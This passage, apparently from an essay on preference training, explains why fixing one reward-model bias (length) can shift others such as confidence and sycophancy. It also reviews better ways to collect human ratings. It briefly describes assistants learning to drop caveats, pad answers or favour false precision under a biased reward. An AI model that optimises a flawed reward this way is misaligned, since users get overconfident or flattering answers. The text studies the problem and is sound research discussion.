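Suppose two assistants each give a short reply half the time and a reply 20 words longer the other half. The first assistant uses the extra words to explain that the evidence for the courthouse date is thin, while the second uses them to praise the architecture. The repaired reward takes off 0.02 points per word and otherwise scores the replies equally, so the short reply scores 0.4 points higher. With β at 0.1, the formula for preference training multiplies the odds of a short reply by exp(0.4 / 0.1), or about 55, and both assistants now give the short reply 98% of the time. This removes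 nearly all of the first assistant's caveats and the second's padding, but a test on stored replies would give the same result for both because it doesn't include what either assistant writes.

The proof describes four cases with the same stored replies, reward model, repair and true measure of quality, but different starting assistants. In one case, training improves quality with no side effects. In another, it improves quality but also changes an unwanted trait. In the other two, quality falls, with such a change in one and without it in the other. Any test based only on what the cases share must give all four the same result, even if it uses the true quality of every stored reply.

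In these cases, traits such as length and confidence follow bell curves. If the repair removes a bonus of *b* points per unit of length, average confidence changes by

−b × C / β

where *C* is the covariance of length and confidence in the starting assistant's replies, a measure of how they vary together. If its shorter replies tend to be more confident, *C* is negative and confidence rises. Stored replies from other models can't show what *C* is for this assistant.

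Ordinary tests still have some value despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard test correlated at 0.61 to 0.75 with how well each model worked in use. But correlations of that size are weak enough that a repair could pass the test and still do harm.

They give a real example from a published method for correcting length bias. With all questions pooled, the method cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares replies to the same question, and in those comparisons the four recent reward models now favoured shorter replies to general requests. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one.

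They advise training an assistant with the repaired reward, or at least using the reward to pick the best of several replies, and then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) of the results as well as their quality. They also suggest repeating the test with at least two different starting assistants and reporting whether the repair changed the overall scale of the scores. Scale matters because halving every score, for instance, leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as doubling β. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

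This approach can only detect changes that someone thinks to measure. Specificity isn't among the three traits, so a developer worried about false precision would need to add it and count how often the assistant gives an exact year when it has grounds only for a decade. The developer would also need some questions with known answers to judge whether the assistant's answers have become better or worse, even if training didn't require any.

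### Changing the ratings themselves

Developers could also collect better judgements in the first place by giving raters sources and enough time to use them. Asking raters to look facts up is not enough, since the crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues did so and still missed most errors. But the researchers didn't compare different amounts of time or put the relevant source next to each claim, which would make checking much easier.

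Careful checking is expensive, but a leading developer could easily afford it. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 to check one long reply by hand. At that price, checking two replies to each of the 33,000 prompts that OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $264,000. Developers would also need to take FLAME's precaution of training on answers the model could have written from its own knowledge.

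Another change is to rate accuracy separately, so that the developer can decide how much an error counts. A rater who makes one overall choice might let good writing outweigh a wrong date, but a developer with a separate accuracy rating could take off three points for the date however well the reply reads. FLAME did this with an automatic checker. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt it, their results supported the gain in accuracy but not the claim that replies stayed as helpful. A separate question may not be enough with human raters, since Hosking's crowdworkers rated errors separately and still reported more factual errors in replies whose only fault was irrelevance.

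Raters may also have no real opinion about some of the choices they make. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer questions they have no opinion on to be cooperative, or form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. A rater who knows nothing about the courthouse might choose "1927" simply because it is more exact. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the results, so letting raters abstain could keep some of these choices out of the training data.

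Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether raters give the same judgement when they see a question again, in different words or in a different order. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing ratings, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. People's values differ on harm, so the effect could be smaller for factual questions. Consistency checks also wouldn't reveal a bias towards exact answers, because a rater who always prefers the exact year would pass every check.

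The most direct change would be to collect ratings only once the outcome is known, such as after a kitchen renovation is finished. The experiments by Sah, Moore and MacCoun support this for human advisers. But ratings of an assistant would arrive months after the reply, perhaps after the company had replaced the model. Users whose plans went badly might also be more likely to report back than those whose plans went well.

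Users who know the outcome may still reward false precision if they give an overall rating. In Yaniv and Foster's experiment on UN membership, most people preferred the narrow range even though they knew it was wrong. It would probably be better to ask the user how many weeks the kitchen took and grade the estimate with a proper scoring rule.
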